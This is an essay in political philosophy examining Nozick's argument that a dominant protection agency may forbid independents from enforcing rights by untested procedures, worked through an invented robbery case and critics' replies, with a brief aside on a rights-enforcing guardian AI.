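# Prohibiting Enforcement Procedures of Unknown Reliability, and Who Decides What Counts as Reliable

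## Private enforcement of rights and the people outside the main protection agency

In political philosophy, private enforcement of rights means that people decide for themselves whether someone has wronged them, and then punish the wrongdoer or take compensation, without a court or police force that acts for everyone. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a group may forbid this to people who never joined it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known modern argument that it may, at least sometimes. Nozick held that a private protection company may stop outsiders from punishing its customers if the outsiders' methods are unreliable, or if nobody has shown them to be reliable. He tried to show that a small but legitimate state could arise from this permission. But someone has to decide which methods count as reliable, and the company that enforces the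 ban is also the most powerful one.

A procedure of justice is any method for deciding whether someone is guilty of violating rights and what punishment or compensation is due. Examples include trial by jury and, to use Nozick's example, consulting tea leaves. The less often a procedure errs, the more reliable it is. A procedure of unknown reliability is one that nobody has shown to be reliable, though it may still be excellent.

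### Locke's state of nature

Nozick's argument starts from a situation without any government, which philosophers call the state of nature. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), described people in this state as free and equal. In his account, they may act and use their belongings as they see fit, without anyone's permission, as long as they follow a moral law that reason can discover. That law forbids harming another person's "life, health, liberty, or possessions".

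Locke argued that a law nobody could enforce would be pointless, so someone in the state of nature must have the right to punish those who break it. Since nobody there has natural authority over anybody else, everyone must have that right, including bystanders. Locke distinguished this right from the right to reparation, which belongs only to the person who suffered the loss, although others may help to collect it. Neither right permits revenge, and a punisher may go only as far as "calm reason and conscience dictate", which for Locke meant far enough to repair the damage and discourage a repetition.

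Locke expected readers to find it strange that everyone has a natural right to punish wrongdoers. He replied that kings punish foreigners who commit crimes in their countries, though a foreigner never consented to the king's laws and owes them no obedience. The right to punish him therefore cannot come from those laws and can only be the right that every human being already has. This reply is awkward for governments, because if their right to punish strangers is just the individual's right exercised by officials, then an individual who has kept that right seems to have the same standing to punish as the government does.

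Locke worried that people in the state of nature, where individuals enforce their own rights, would judge cases badly. They would favour themselves and their friends, punish others too harshly out of anger, and be careless and lenient when the injury was somebody else's. The state of nature also lacks a settled law that everyone acknowledges, and a victim who is in the right may be too weak to enforce their claim. Locke thought that government was the proper remedy, and that people create one by handing over their individual power to punish.

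Locke did not think that just any government would do. He argued that an absolute monarch also judges his own case, and his subjects may not even question the result, whereas a man who judges wrongly in the state of nature has to answer for it to the rest of mankind. Nobody can be sure, he wrote, that the will of a ruler who commands 100,000 men is better than other people's, "though his force be 100,000 times stronger". His complaint about biased judges therefore applies to powerful enforcers as well as to private individuals.

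### How one agency comes to dominate

Nozick adopted this starting point, but before concluding that people need a government, he asked how far they could get through voluntary arrangements, with everyone acting within their rights. He chose a version of anarchy in which people generally behave as they should, because if a state would improve on even the best anarchy one could reasonably hope for, there is good reason to have one. He still expected feuds, in which each side believes the other has punished it too harshly and retaliates, and neither can give the other enough assurance that the matter is closed.

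In his account, people first form mutual-protection associations, whose members all answer one another's calls for help. This is tiresome, since everyone is always on duty and any cantankerous or paranoid member can summon the rest. So some people start protection agencies, which sell policies covering detection, arrest, judgment and punishment. An agency needs some procedure for finding out which complaints are justified, if only to avoid fighting over unjustified ones. Eventually two agencies reach opposite verdicts, and one tries to punish a man whom the other is defending. One agency may keep winning such fights, so that the loser's clients switch to it. Each may win near its own headquarters, so that clients move or switch agencies until the territories separate. Or the two may be evenly matched, see that constant fighting is wasteful, and agree to accept the rulings of a common court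 of appeal. Whichever happens, almost everyone in a given area ends up under a single system. The dominant agency is the protection agency that is stronger than any other enforcer in its territory.

Nozick argued that the market for protection tends towards monopoly, unlike the market for shoes, because the value of protection is relative. A second-rate pair of shoes still keeps the rain out when the neighbours own better ones, but a second-rate protection policy loses value with every neighbour who buys the best, because the rival agencies may fight. Customers move to the strongest agency and the weaker ones decline. Nobody in this account sets out to found a state, which Nozick considered a point in its favour. He called it an invisible-hand explanation, one in which a pattern that looks designed emerges from people pursuing other ends.

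The derivation of the state is weakest where the agencies agree on a common court of appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that calling the result one unified system seems to obscure the separate agencies that still exist within it. They may still compete on price and on the kind of protection they sell, perhaps too much for the whole to count as a state. This gap does little to help a person who has joined none of the agencies, because she faces their combined strength whether or not they form a state.

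### Ana and Ben

An independent is someone who has not joined the dominant agency and enforces her own rights. Nozick supposed that a few independents, or only one, might live among the agency's many clients. He suggested that this could have happened in North America if settlers had not driven the native peoples off their land and some of those peoples had declined to join the settlers' society. Locke had already allowed for the possibility, since he held that nobody may force another person into civil society.

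The discussion from here on uses an invented case. Ana is an independent whose house has been robbed. She investigates using her own method, questioning neighbours and weighing what they tell her. She concludes that the robber was Ben, a client of the dominant agency, and sets out to punish him. Nobody has checked how often her method gets things right. Ben says he is innocent, and his agency does not yet know whether to believe him. The case does not specify whether he did it.

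*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* considers several policies the agency could adopt toward people like Ana. Clients could keep independents off their land, but this would leave holes in the agency's territory and would fail against anyone able to retaliate across a boundary. The agency could also let Ana proceed, investigate afterwards, and punish her only if she had punished an innocent man or punished too harshly. This respects Ana's right to enforce her own rights, but Ben suffers for any mistake, and no later finding helps him if she has killed him.

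So the agency will want to step in beforehand, and clients will prefer agencies that promise to. It might stop Ana from punishing Ben until it has investigated the robbery itself. It might also announce that it will punish anyone who punishes a client without first using a particular kind of procedure, even if the client turns out to be guilty. Ana can object to both policies that Ben robbed her, so he has no right against the punishment she intends, and that it is not her fault the agency doesn't know this. If her belief is true, the agency is protecting a robber from the person he robbed. Nozick gave this argument to the independent in his own example, and asked whether the same reasoning would oblige Ben to stand still and take the punishment.

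Ana's method can produce a false conviction, which finds an innocent person guilty, or a false acquittal, which finds a guilty person innocent. Suppose she has judged ten suspects, six of them guilty, and found against five of the guilty and one of the innocent. She has made one error of each kind. The two count equally in her error rate, but they harm different people. The false conviction harms an innocent man, while the false acquittal leaves a victim, quite possibly Ana herself, without redress. Nozick holds that the danger of punishing the innocent, or of punishing the guilty too much, can be a reason to prohibit her procedure, but that the danger of letting the guilty go cannot.

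### The dilemma

Nozick was arguing against the individualist anarchist, who believes in strong individual rights and concludes from them that every state is immoral. The economist Murray Rothbard was the leading champion of this position in the later twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Nozick's project to his encounter with Rothbard. The dispute is uncomfortable for Nozick because the anarchist relies on the same rights he does. Neither can appeal to an original contract in which everyone gave up the power to punish, because both deny that people at large ever made one.

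An agency that suppresses peaceful rivals would stop Ana from punishing a man who robbed her, or punish her for doing so. The anarchist asks what right Ana would violate by punishing him that the agency does not violate when it punishes robbers. If there is none, the agency wrongs her. It cannot claim special authority, because on Nozick's account an agency's legitimate powers are only the sum of the rights its clients have transferred to it. If no client has the right to stop Ana, the agency does not have it either, however many clients it has.

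The agency also cannot justify itself by arguing that fewer rights violations will occur overall once it has stopped others from enforcing rights themselves. Nozick regarded rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of protecting rights. His example is a mob that will rampage through a town unless someone punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Punishing him might well reduce the total number of violations, but it is still forbidden. If Ana would violate nobody's rights, the same limit protects her.

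If the agency tolerates Ana and anyone else who enforces rights without its permission, the agency is hard to call a state. Nozick required a state to announce that, as far as it is able, it will punish everyone it discovers using force without its permission. He did not require it to succeed in monopolising force, since states survive alongside mafias and armed gangs. An agency that recognises Ana's equal right to punish cannot make that announcement, so it is just a large firm with many customers.

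So an agency that suppresses peaceful rival enforcers seems to violate rights, and one that tolerates them is not a state. Anarchists also object that a state forces some people to pay for the protection of others. Reference works disagree about whether this second objection applies to Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick: Political Philosophy* describes him as accepting taxes for police, courts and an army, while the Stanford entry maintains that his minimal state imposes none and that he chose his words poorly where they suggest otherwise. The objection to suppressing rivals applies on either reading, and it is the one that Ana's case raises.

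Nozick needs an objection to Ana's conduct that does not apply equally to the agency's and that holds even if Ben is guilty. He looks for one in the risk that her procedure imposes on Ben and in the fact that nobody has shown the procedure to be reliable. He also grants that Ana has as much right as the agency to judge procedures, although only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgment.

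The same question arises for a guardian AI, a system with the power to enforce a basic set of rights over everyone in a territory. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes one that would keep the peace between countries and block rival systems that might overpower it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) sketches one that would enforce a short universal code in every settled star system, with perfect reliability and nobody able to challenge it. Such a system would hold the dominant agency's position with a far greater advantage in strength. The people under it would need to know who had judged its procedures reliable, and whether anyone but the system itself could judge them.

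## Nozick's case for stopping enforcers whose methods are unreliable or untested

Nozick sets out his objection to people like Ana in the fifth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, over about twenty pages that change direction more than once. He proposes a right, doubts whether a guilty person can have it, builds a substitute that does without it, and then admits that he isn't sure the substitute was the better choice. Laid out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

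1. A protection agency has no rights of its own. It has only the rights that its clients held as individuals and handed over.
2. Anyone may resist when others try to apply an unreliable or unfair procedure of justice to him.
3. Anyone may also resist a procedure if nobody has shown him that it is reliable and fair, because he has a right to that showing.
4. Clients can hand both rights to their agency, which may then stop such procedures for them.
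5. A guilty client, however, may have no such rights to hand over.
6. Even so, a person who knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds may not do it without properly finding out that the condition holds.
7. Everyone knows that punishing a man violates his rights unless he is guilty, and someone who relies on an unreliable procedure has not properly found out that he is.
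8. Anyone may punish a person who breaks the rule in step 6, after properly finding out that she broke it.
9. So the agency may punish someone who used an unreliable procedure to punish a client, even if the client was guilty.

If every client were innocent, the first four steps would do. The others are there because Ben may really have robbed Ana's house.

### Tea leaves and untested methods

Nozick gives two grounds for prohibiting an independent's procedure. The first is that people know it is too risky, meaning it is more likely than other procedures to punish the innocent or overpunish the guilty. His example is an independent who consults tea leaves. The second is that nobody knows that it is *not* risky. This second ground applies to Ana's method, which may still be better than the agency's.

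If the tea-leaf reader punishes people often, everyone has reason to fear him, and Nozick thinks anyone may stop him in self-defence. But Nozick thinks others may also stop a man who enforces his rights this way only once every ten years, even though he causes no general fear. The reason for stopping him must therefore be what he is about to do to one particular person.

Nozick applies this prohibition only to procedures much riskier than one's own. He argues that people must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own, because everyone's favourite procedure is slightly riskier than somebody else's, and people of good will differ in how they weigh false convictions against false acquittals.

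### Why the agency depends on Ben's rights

Nozick accepts an awkward consequence of the rule that an agency has only its clients' rights. Suppose a hundred independents each use a method that is only slightly dangerous, so that none is worth stopping on its own, but together they make life dangerous for everybody. Someone would have to choose which of them may carry on, and Nozick denies that any agency, however dominant, has the right to do so. No individual has a right to do something on condition that 51 percent of the others agree, so individuals have no such right to pool. The independents could agree among themselves to draw lots for a limited number of permits. But each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others held back, and nobody could show that his particular activity should be the one to stop.

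Nozick also rejects an argument from fairness. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls had proposed that people who benefit from a just cooperative scheme owe the others the same restraint the others have shown. If the clients could enforce that debt, they could tell Ana that they have given up private punishment, that she is safer for it, and that she must give it up too. Nozick replies with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days when your own day comes. He thinks you don't have to take your turn, because people cannot put you in debt by giving you things you never asked for.

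So the agency may stop Ana only if Ben already had the right to stop her on his own, and Nozick has to say what that right is.

### The right to be shown

The natural candidate for justifying the prohibition is a procedural right, the right to have one's guilt decided only by a reliable and fair procedure. Nozick concedes that the natural-rights tradition gives little guidance about such rights. He considers whether a person may insist on a system known to be reliable, and asks, "Known to whom?" If only the people running the system must know it is reliable, then Ana, the enforcer, needs only to know that her own method is reliable, and Ben, the accused, has no say. If the accused must know it, then someone who trusts only tea leaves can object to every court, and so can someone who cannot concentrate on a description of how the court works.

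Requiring approval in advance is no better, because a criminal could refuse to approve anybody's procedure and then legitimately punish whoever tried to punish him. No individual can have that right, so no agency can get it from its clients.

Nozick settles on an intermediate position, the right to be shown. A person has a right that information sufficient to show that the procedure is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use, be available to the public or to him. This puts him in a position to know, whether or not he uses the information. In a note, Nozick doubts that someone who says he hasn't got around to reading it may go on resisting a well-known procedure, though perhaps others should allow him a little extra time.

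Once the information is available, the accused must consider it conscientiously. If he finds the procedure unreliable or unfair, he may resist it. If he finds it acceptable, he must submit, in the limited sense that he must not punish people for using it on him. He may still resist the verdict if he is innocent, and nobody may force him to take part in the proceedings, because his guilt has not yet been established.

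Ana would therefore have to explain to Ben how she questions people, how she decides whom to believe, and how often she has been right. She may be unable to do the last, because someone who has investigated one robbery has no track record, whereas an agency with thousands of cases does. Ben can transfer his right to his agency, which will publish a list of the procedures it accepts and punish people who use others on its clients.

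A contribution to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) answers Nozick's question by appealing to what a bystander needs to know, instead of a right to be shown. Suppose Crusoe has wronged Friday, and Friday goes to collect restitution. A bystander who knows nothing of the wrong may come into conflict with him. A public trial lets the bystander examine Friday's accusation and hear Crusoe's answer. Friday needs the trial for his own sake, because he enforces his claim at his own risk and is responsible for any conflict with the bystander, but Crusoe has no special right to it. If this is correct, Ana would not wrong a guilty Ben by acting alone, but she would be responsible if an agency that doesn't know what she knows got in her way. That responsibility gives her a reason to put up with an interruption, but it doesn't give the agency a reason to punish her after it learns she was right.

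### If Ben did it

An innocent Ben can clearly complain about a procedure that is likely to convict him anyway, but it is much harder to say what a guilty Ben could complain about. Nozick asks what a guilty man would be defending himself against: "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" If a guilty client has no right to resist, he has no such right to transfer to his protective agency, and the agency cannot tell from the outside which of its clients are guilty.

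The legal theorist Randy Barnett replied to Nozick in 1977 that there are no natural procedural rights. He held that innocent people may defend themselves against every procedure and guilty people against none, and that reliability matters only as a practical way to tell the innocent from the guilty. The philosopher Lamont Rodgers, who quotes this reply, thinks it leaves people without guidance when they need it, since they often don't know who violated whose rights.

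In *Procedural Rights*, Wellman (2015) reaches much the same conclusion as Barnett through a stranger case, which Adams retells in *Grounding Procedural Rights* in order to answer it. Someone commits a robbery in Justland, a country with excellent courts, and nobody can find the robber. After long public discussion, ten million citizens vote by a two-thirds majority to punish somebody chosen by lottery. The lottery picks Sandra, who by chance is the robber. Wellman argues that the citizens violate none of Sandra's rights, because she forfeited her right against punishment when she committed the crime. They deserve blame, but in his view that is a judgement about them, not about anything they owed her. If he is right, a guilty Ben has no complaint against the use of tea leaves, let alone Ana's interviews.

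Rodgers defends procedural rights with two cases. In both, somebody tramples Bob's prized azaleas, costing him $500. In the first, Bob lists twenty suspects, rolls a twenty-sided die, and takes $500 from Tom, whose number came up. Tom was drunk that night and doesn't know whether he did it. In the second, Bob has reliable camera footage and a matching footprint, shows them to Tom, and takes the money when Tom refuses to pay. Most people will think Bob acts wrongly in the die case, even if Tom did trample the flowers, and Rodgers thinks a procedural right best explains this.

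But in the second version, Bob both has better evidence and shows it to Tom. The comparison can't establish which of these differences matters, and the answer is very important for Ana's case. Tom's drunkenness also makes the case easier than Nozick's. Tom needs to see the evidence because he doesn't know what he did, whereas Ben presumably remembers breaking into Ana's house if he did it.

One of the two foundations Adams offers for procedural rights is the right not to bear unreasonable risks. If I take all but one bullet out of a revolver, fire it at you for fun and hit an empty chamber, I have wronged you even though you are unhurt. Yet Adams grants that the relevant risk is of *wrongful* punishment, which a guilty person no longer runs. The claim people can derive from this right is to a punishment system that includes trials, and they hold it against their society rather than any one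 person. If a woman in the state of nature has done her fair share towards setting up courts, but has none because others did not do theirs, she does not breach this claim by punishing someone alone. Her situation is very close to Ana's.

The other foundation, a right to security, better explains why the guilty can complain. Sandra can complain that the citizens would have punished her even if she had been innocent. Adams argues that she could not forfeit her right against such treatment by committing a robbery. I think this is the best available answer to Nozick's question about the guilty man's complaint. It probably applies to punishment decided by tea leaves as well as by lottery. It applies much less well to Ana, because she wants to punish the robber and would leave Ben alone if she thought he was innocent, and her untested method may be very good at telling whether he is.

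Stewart (2020), in *Procedural Rights and Factual Accuracy*, instead bases procedural rights on the state's duty to treat everyone under its laws as free and equal members of one legal order. Guilty people are still members, so they keep these rights. But Nozick can't use this argument, because his own has to start before there is a state.

### A rule about what the punisher knows

Nozick did not want his conclusion to depend on whether a guilty person has procedural rights, so he based his argument on what Ana knows rather than on Ben's rights. Someone who uses an unreliable procedure, he argued, is in no position to know that the other person deserves punishment. Yet in the state of nature everyone has a right to punish wrongdoers, and that seems to include people who don't know who the wrongdoers are. Nozick treated this as a matter of wording. We can say that the person lacks the right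 until she knows, or that she has the right but does wrong by using it in ignorance. He chose the second wording, though he thought that if the choice made any difference, it made his argument look weaker.

Nozick gave the example of two thieves. Suppose anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, and a man takes an object without knowing that its holder stole it. He has a right to take it, and the first thief has no complaint, but the man still acts wrongly because, for all he knows, he is robbing the owner.

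The general rule behind this is the epistemic principle, which Nozick gave in three versions:

- Suppose that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held. Then nobody may do it without knowing that the condition holds.
- Suppose that a person *knows* that the act would violate someone's rights unless the condition held. Then she may not do it without knowing that the condition holds.
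- Suppose, again, that she knows this. Then she may not do the act unless she has ascertained that the condition holds, and has done so from "the best feasible position" for finding out.

In Ana's case, the act is punishing Ben and the condition is that Ben is guilty. The first version would bind her even if she did not know that punishing the innocent is wrong. The second would excuse her in that case, but Nozick thought this did not matter, since we may assume everyone knows that it is wrong.

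Under both versions, the question is whether Ana knows that Ben robbed her. If he is innocent, she does not, because nobody can know what is false. If he is guilty, the answer depends on what knowledge requires. Some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it, whether or not anyone has tested the method. If they are right and Ana's method is reliable, she knows that Ben robbed her and violates neither version. Others also require good evidence that the method works. Ana lacks that evidence, so by their standard she violates both. The second ground for prohibition, that a method is untested, therefore rests on a view about knowledge that Nozick does not argue for here.

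The third version avoids some of this. Nozick offered it partly because a sceptic who denies that anybody knows anything could otherwise use the principle to forbid all punishment. He presented it as the least demanding of the three, and it is when answering the sceptic, since a person can do the best that is feasible without being certain. But it can also be stricter than the others. Suppose Ana saw Ben climb out of her window in broad daylight, and has known him for years. She knows he did it, so she satisfies the first two versions. The agency, however, has detectives and a laboratory and could have investigated more thoroughly. If "best feasible" means the best position anyone could reach, she fails the third.

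If it means the best position that *Ana* could reach, she passes once she has done everything in her power, as does any careful independent with few resources. The principle then gives the agency no case against her, though the tea-leaf reader still fails because he could have questioned the neighbours. With the other meaning, the best-equipped enforcer may punish and perhaps nobody else may. Nozick does not say which he meant.

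### Who may punish Ana?

Nozick's answer depends on what Ana plans to do to Ben, because he distinguishes acts that people would fear if they expected them from acts they would not. If she quietly takes back the value of what she lost, and Ben was the robber and the amount is right, Nozick would let her keep it. If Ben turns out to be innocent, she may have to compensate him in full. Nozick thinks the agency may prohibit her act and punish her for it only if she inflicts something people fear, such as a beating or imprisonment.

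Nozick says that anyone may punish a person who breaks the epistemic principle. This is surprising in a book so strict about rights. Locke's universal right to punish applies to people who wrong others, and if Ben is guilty, Ana has not wronged him by giving him the punishment he deserves. Nozick agrees that an unreliable punisher violates no right of the guilty person, and he infers that the rights of others are not the only limits on what people may do. That may be true, but it does not follow that others may use force against someone who oversteps one of these other limits.

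Nozick does not base the claim on deterrence. Punishing unreliable enforcers would discourage them from trying their methods on innocent people, but as he says, not everything that helps to deter is permissible.

Nozick compares unreliable enforcement to Russian roulette. A man who points a partly loaded revolver at somebody and pulls the trigger has imposed a risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and others may punish him for it. Nozick argues that an unreliable enforcer likewise imposes risks on others, even when his procedure gets a particular case right. But the person facing the revolver has a right not to be shot, whereas a guilty Ben has no right against the punishment he is about to get. A closer comparison would be firing the revolver at someone you were permitted to shoot. Nozick could answer that the risk consists in the real chance, given what Ana knew, that Ben was innocent. But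 Wellman points out that people who treat risk as purely a matter of what somebody knows may deny that risky behaviour wrongs anyone when no harm comes of it.

Wellman also tests the claim that third parties may step in. In his example, a person takes twenty dollars that she believes belong to someone else, though she is entitled to them. To step in, an onlooker who knows the truth would have to tell her that the money is hers, but that he will stop her from taking it because she thinks it isn't. Wellman finds this absurd. The philosopher John Simmons, whom he quotes, disagrees about a similar case and calls the taking theft.

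Wellman's test poses a problem for the agency if it punishes Ana after she has punished Ben, but not if it steps in beforehand, when it doesn't yet know whether Ben is guilty. Suppose the agency has investigated and found that Ben was the robber and that Ana's punishment fitted the crime. To punish her now, it has to tell her that Ben got what he deserved and that she must suffer for having been badly placed to know it. This is less absurd than Wellman's example, since criminal law in many countries punishes attempts that could never have succeeded, such as trying to kill a man who is already dead. But those countries have legislatures, and Nozick needs a right that each individual would have without a legislature.

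Libertarians in particular should also worry about where this leads. Rodgers warns that once natural-rights theorists call actions impermissible although they violate nobody's rights, they endanger some of the freedoms they defend, and legal paternalism may become permissible. Rodgers takes this as a reason to accept procedural rights. Nozick himself says that his argument would go "much more smoothly" with them, and that he isn't sure whether to focus on the punisher's knowledge or on the rights of the person she punishes. Without procedural rights, I don't think Nozick has shown that anyone may punish Ana for punishing a guilty man.

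### A ban or a delay

Nozick is mostly more cautious about intervening *before* a punishment. If the agency knows that Ana's procedure is reliable, it must accept her verdict. If it considers the procedure unreliable, or doesn't know how reliable it is, it need not presume that Ben is guilty. It may protect him while it promptly investigates, but must let the punishment go ahead if it finds him guilty. Ignorance seems a good enough reason for this delay, because Ana can still punish Ben next month if he turns out to be guilty, but nobody can undo his death if she kills him today.

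Nozick allows someone to punish a breach of the epistemic principle only if they have ascertained, from the best position to do so, that the breach took place. This is easy when the method is reading tea leaves. But the agency's only complaint about Ana's method is that it doesn't know whether the method works, which is different from having found that it doesn't. By Nozick's own rule, then, the agency may not punish her until it has investigated her method and found it unreliable.

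Nozick concludes the argument by allowing an agency to punish someone who uses an "unreliable or unfair" procedure. In the summary that follows almost immediately, he allows everyone to punish those who use "unknown or unreliable" ones. Nothing in between supports adding "unknown", except perhaps the right to be shown that a procedure is reliable, and a guilty client may not have that right.

A delay can still turn into a ban, because the investigation Nozick describes is into Ben's guilt, not Ana's method. The agency will judge his guilt by its own procedure, and if it does not find him guilty, it will presumably go on protecting him. Ana may therefore act on her verdict only when the agency reaches the same one. If the agency wrongly clears Ben, she never gets to act, however good her method was.

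Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof about reliability. Under the right to be shown, Ana must demonstrate that her procedure is reliable, while under the duty to investigate promptly, the agency must find out whether it is. Nozick asks in parentheses who bears this burden but does not answer.

### What the agency owes her

Nozick thinks the agency usually has to compensate her for making her wait. He uses two measures of compensation. *Full* compensation leaves a person as well off as if nobody had interfered. Compensation for *disadvantages* covers only the ways in which the interference leaves her worse off than people normally are, so it does not make up for losing an unusually profitable opportunity.

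Suppose the agency takes three weeks to investigate. Ana loses $600 in ordinary wages because she has to stay home and guard her house, and $300 because she misses an exceptionally good deal. If her procedure is relatively unreliable, the agency owes her about $600. If nobody knew how reliable it was, the agency owes her the full $900 if it turns out to be reliable and about $600 if it doesn't. The agency may recover the money from Ben if he falsely claimed to be innocent, which gives guilty clients a reason not to lie. Nozick notes that this may also scare some innocent clients out of saying they are innocent when the evidence against them looks overwhelming.

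Nozick normally requires full compensation from someone who has crossed another person's boundary. By requiring it here, he treats the agency as having taken something that belonged to the reliable but untested enforcer. This requirement fits a delay much better than a punishment. It also gives the agency a financial reason to conclude that the enforcer's method was unreliable, or never to test it.

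When a prohibition lasts, Nozick applies a different rule, which he calls the principle of compensation. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and since almost everybody drives, losing the car is a serious handicap. The people who gain safety from the ban must therefore compensate for the handicap by paying the difference between the cost of taxis and the cost of running a car. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people is owed nothing, because that is not a normal part of anyone's life.

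Nozick puts Ana in the same position as the epileptic. If she may no longer punish the agency's clients, she can't credibly threaten them, and they could rob her at little risk. The clients must compensate her for this, and the cheapest way is usually to protect her against themselves. The agency may charge her for this protection up to what her own enforcement used to cost, and it must cover the rest of the price if she can't pay it without hardship. It doesn't have to protect her from other independents. Ana then has roughly the security she had before, but through the agency's procedure instead of her own. If she thinks that procedure is bad, the principle of compensation doesn't address her objection.

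### Whether risk is a matter between two people

Nozick admits that he has not solved the underlying problem of how much risk a person may impose on another before violating the other's rights. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act that scores above some threshold. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold could be no higher than a penny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10,000 worth of damage scores $10, a thousand times that limit, and a rule this strict would forbid almost everyone from driving. Nozick doubts that the tradition can draw the line in a principled way.

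In his doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argued that Nozick's account of when people may forcibly prevent risky acts was radically mistaken, and that the reasons for this exposed the limits of Nozick's state-of-nature approach. He discussed acts, such as driving, that people do for legitimate purposes but that create risks for others. He objected to Nozick's assumption that any rule about such acts must be one that a single person, alone in the state of nature, could rightfully enforce. He also rejected Nozick's assumption that we should look at each risky act in isolation, as something one person does to another. In ordinary life people bear risks from many others at once, and nearly everyone both creates and bears them. Rabinowitz thought it better to decide what overall result we want and then adopt the public rules that come closest to producing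 it. He added that further principles, probably democratic ones, must determine who may issue and enforce such rules, since it would be odd if just anybody could.

This would change Ana's case. Her community might have a rule that nobody may punish a robber without first holding a hearing before two neighbours with no stake in the matter, because the rule reduces wrongful punishments overall. If Ana punished Ben without a hearing, she would break a public rule, and it would no longer matter whether a guilty Ben had any complaint of his own. The hundred slightly dangerous independents would also no longer be puzzling, because a public rule could limit their number.

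Nozick's approach handles some cases without adding up everyone's risks. The man with the tea leaves endangers one identifiable person once in ten years, and adding up the risks does little to explain why his victim, if innocent, may resist. Rabinowitz's approach works better when the danger comes from many people together, or when the person punished turns out to be guilty.

But it requires some people to have a right that others lack, the right to make and enforce the rules, and the individualist anarchist denies that anyone has such a special right. Rabinowitz thought the minimal state could survive his criticism, but concluded that it must use democratic procedures to choose the people who make these rules. That would still have been a large concession for Nozick, because he had promised the anarchist a state that claims no right that Ana lacks.

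## Nozick on who decides: everyone may judge, but only the strongest agency can enforce its judgment

Nozick promised a state that claims no right Ana lacks. That promise is hardest to keep when she and the agency disagree about her method. She thinks her way of questioning neighbours is reliable and the agency's staff think it isn't, though both have considered the matter honestly.

Nozick described a dispute like this, in which two groups each trust their own procedures and believe that the other's are very dangerous. He doubted that a further procedure would reconcile them, since they might also disagree about that procedure and how to choose it. Telling them that whoever is right should win doesn't help either, because each group will think it is right and fight. Each may also think that fighting is better than losing, and one of them may be correct.

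Nozick gave nobody, including the state, special authority to settle doubts about whether a procedure is reliable. He argued that a state may fail to settle them, and gave the example of the president of Yale, who did not think that the Black Panthers, members of a militant Black political party, could get a fair trial. He also asked what sort of person could hand over every moral decision to an outside procedure and accept any result.

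### The list of approved methods

In Nozick's account, a protective agency may forbid any procedure that it finds unreliable or unfair, or that it knows too little about. But it may not punish people merely for using a procedure it had not approved beforehand. If individuals had that right, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish anyone who tried to punish him. Individuals therefore have no such right to transfer to an agency. Nozick also denies that being less partial than the criminal would give an agency the right, because nothing guarantees its impartiality.

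Even so, the agency will publish its list of accepted procedures, and perhaps another of rejected ones. Its clients want it to discourage bad procedures, so it will keep the list up to date and cover every publicly known method. Nozick remarked that "it would take a brave soul indeed" to use a known method not yet on the list, so the arrangement sounds very much like a requirement of prior approval.

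Whether the agency has a right of prior approval matters only when an unlisted method is reliable. Suppose Ana punishes Ben by a method that nobody at the agency has examined. If she needed a licence, the agency could punish her for not having one, even if its examiners later found her method reliable. Without a right of prior approval, the agency must examine the method first and leave her alone if it finds the method reliable. So Nozick can consistently deny this right while allowing the agency to publish its findings and punish people who use methods it has examined and rejected, but he cannot consistently allow it to punish someone just because her method is not on the list.

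In practice Ana may not notice the difference. She can't tell beforehand how the examiners will rule, and she faces punishment if they rule against her, so it is prudent to ask first. The agency also decides how much information is enough. If its examiners never assess her method, the agency can keep forbidding it as too little known. Nozick requires the agency to be prompt when it investigates whether a client is guilty, but he sets no deadline for examining a method, so a slow agency could in effect require prior approval.

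### How one agency ends up exercising everyone's right

Nozick insisted that the agency claims no monopoly, because it grants Ana the same right to stop defective procedures that it exercises for its clients.

The right to stop defective procedures includes a right to stop others from exercising it wrongly, so people who disagree cannot all exercise it at once, whereas strong and weak people alike can use a right to walk in a forest at the same time. Suppose the agency's staff decide that Ana's interviews are unreliable and prevent her from punishing Ben. Ana decides that they have misjudged her method, and if she is correct, they are interfering with her wrongly and she has a right to stop them. They think she is mistaken about this too, so they claim a right to stop her from stopping them. Each side could keep claiming a right to stop the other, but the agency has more guards. From then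 on, Ana and everyone else in the territory can exercise the right only when the agency lets them.

Nozick called the agency's position a de facto monopoly because the agency claims no exclusive right but is the only one able to exercise a right that everyone has. In the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, a state must claim to be the sole authoriser of violence. Nozick's agency makes no such claim, so he loosened this condition to require only that the agency be the territory's sole effective judge of when violence is permissible. He sometimes called it "a statelike entity" to remind readers of the change. The agency does not even interfere when two independents are content to settle a quarrel by their own methods.

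Nozick also uses the loosened condition to answer the anarchist's dilemma, in which an agency either suppresses peaceful enforcers or fails to be a state. His agency acknowledges that Ana has an equal right, but it still counts as a state because she cannot use that right against it.

### Defective, or only believed to be

Everyone's right is a right to act correctly, so it allows the agency to stop only procedures that really are defective or that nobody has shown to be sound. But the agency's staff can only act on what they believe. They see themselves as stopping a defective procedure, while Ana sees them as stopping one they merely *think* is defective. Suppose they examine fifty methods, rightly ban ten, and mistakenly ban two sound ones whose users had given the staff all the information they needed. On Nozick's account, the staff had a right to impose the first ten bans but not the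 other two. The two independents may resist, but they will lose because the agency is stronger.

Nozick wrote that his explanation "does not assume or claim that might makes right", but added that "might does make enforced prohibitions", even if nobody believes that the mighty are specially entitled to have their view prevail. He agreed with anarchist critics such as Murray Rothbard and Roy Childs that strength adds nothing to the agency's moral standing.

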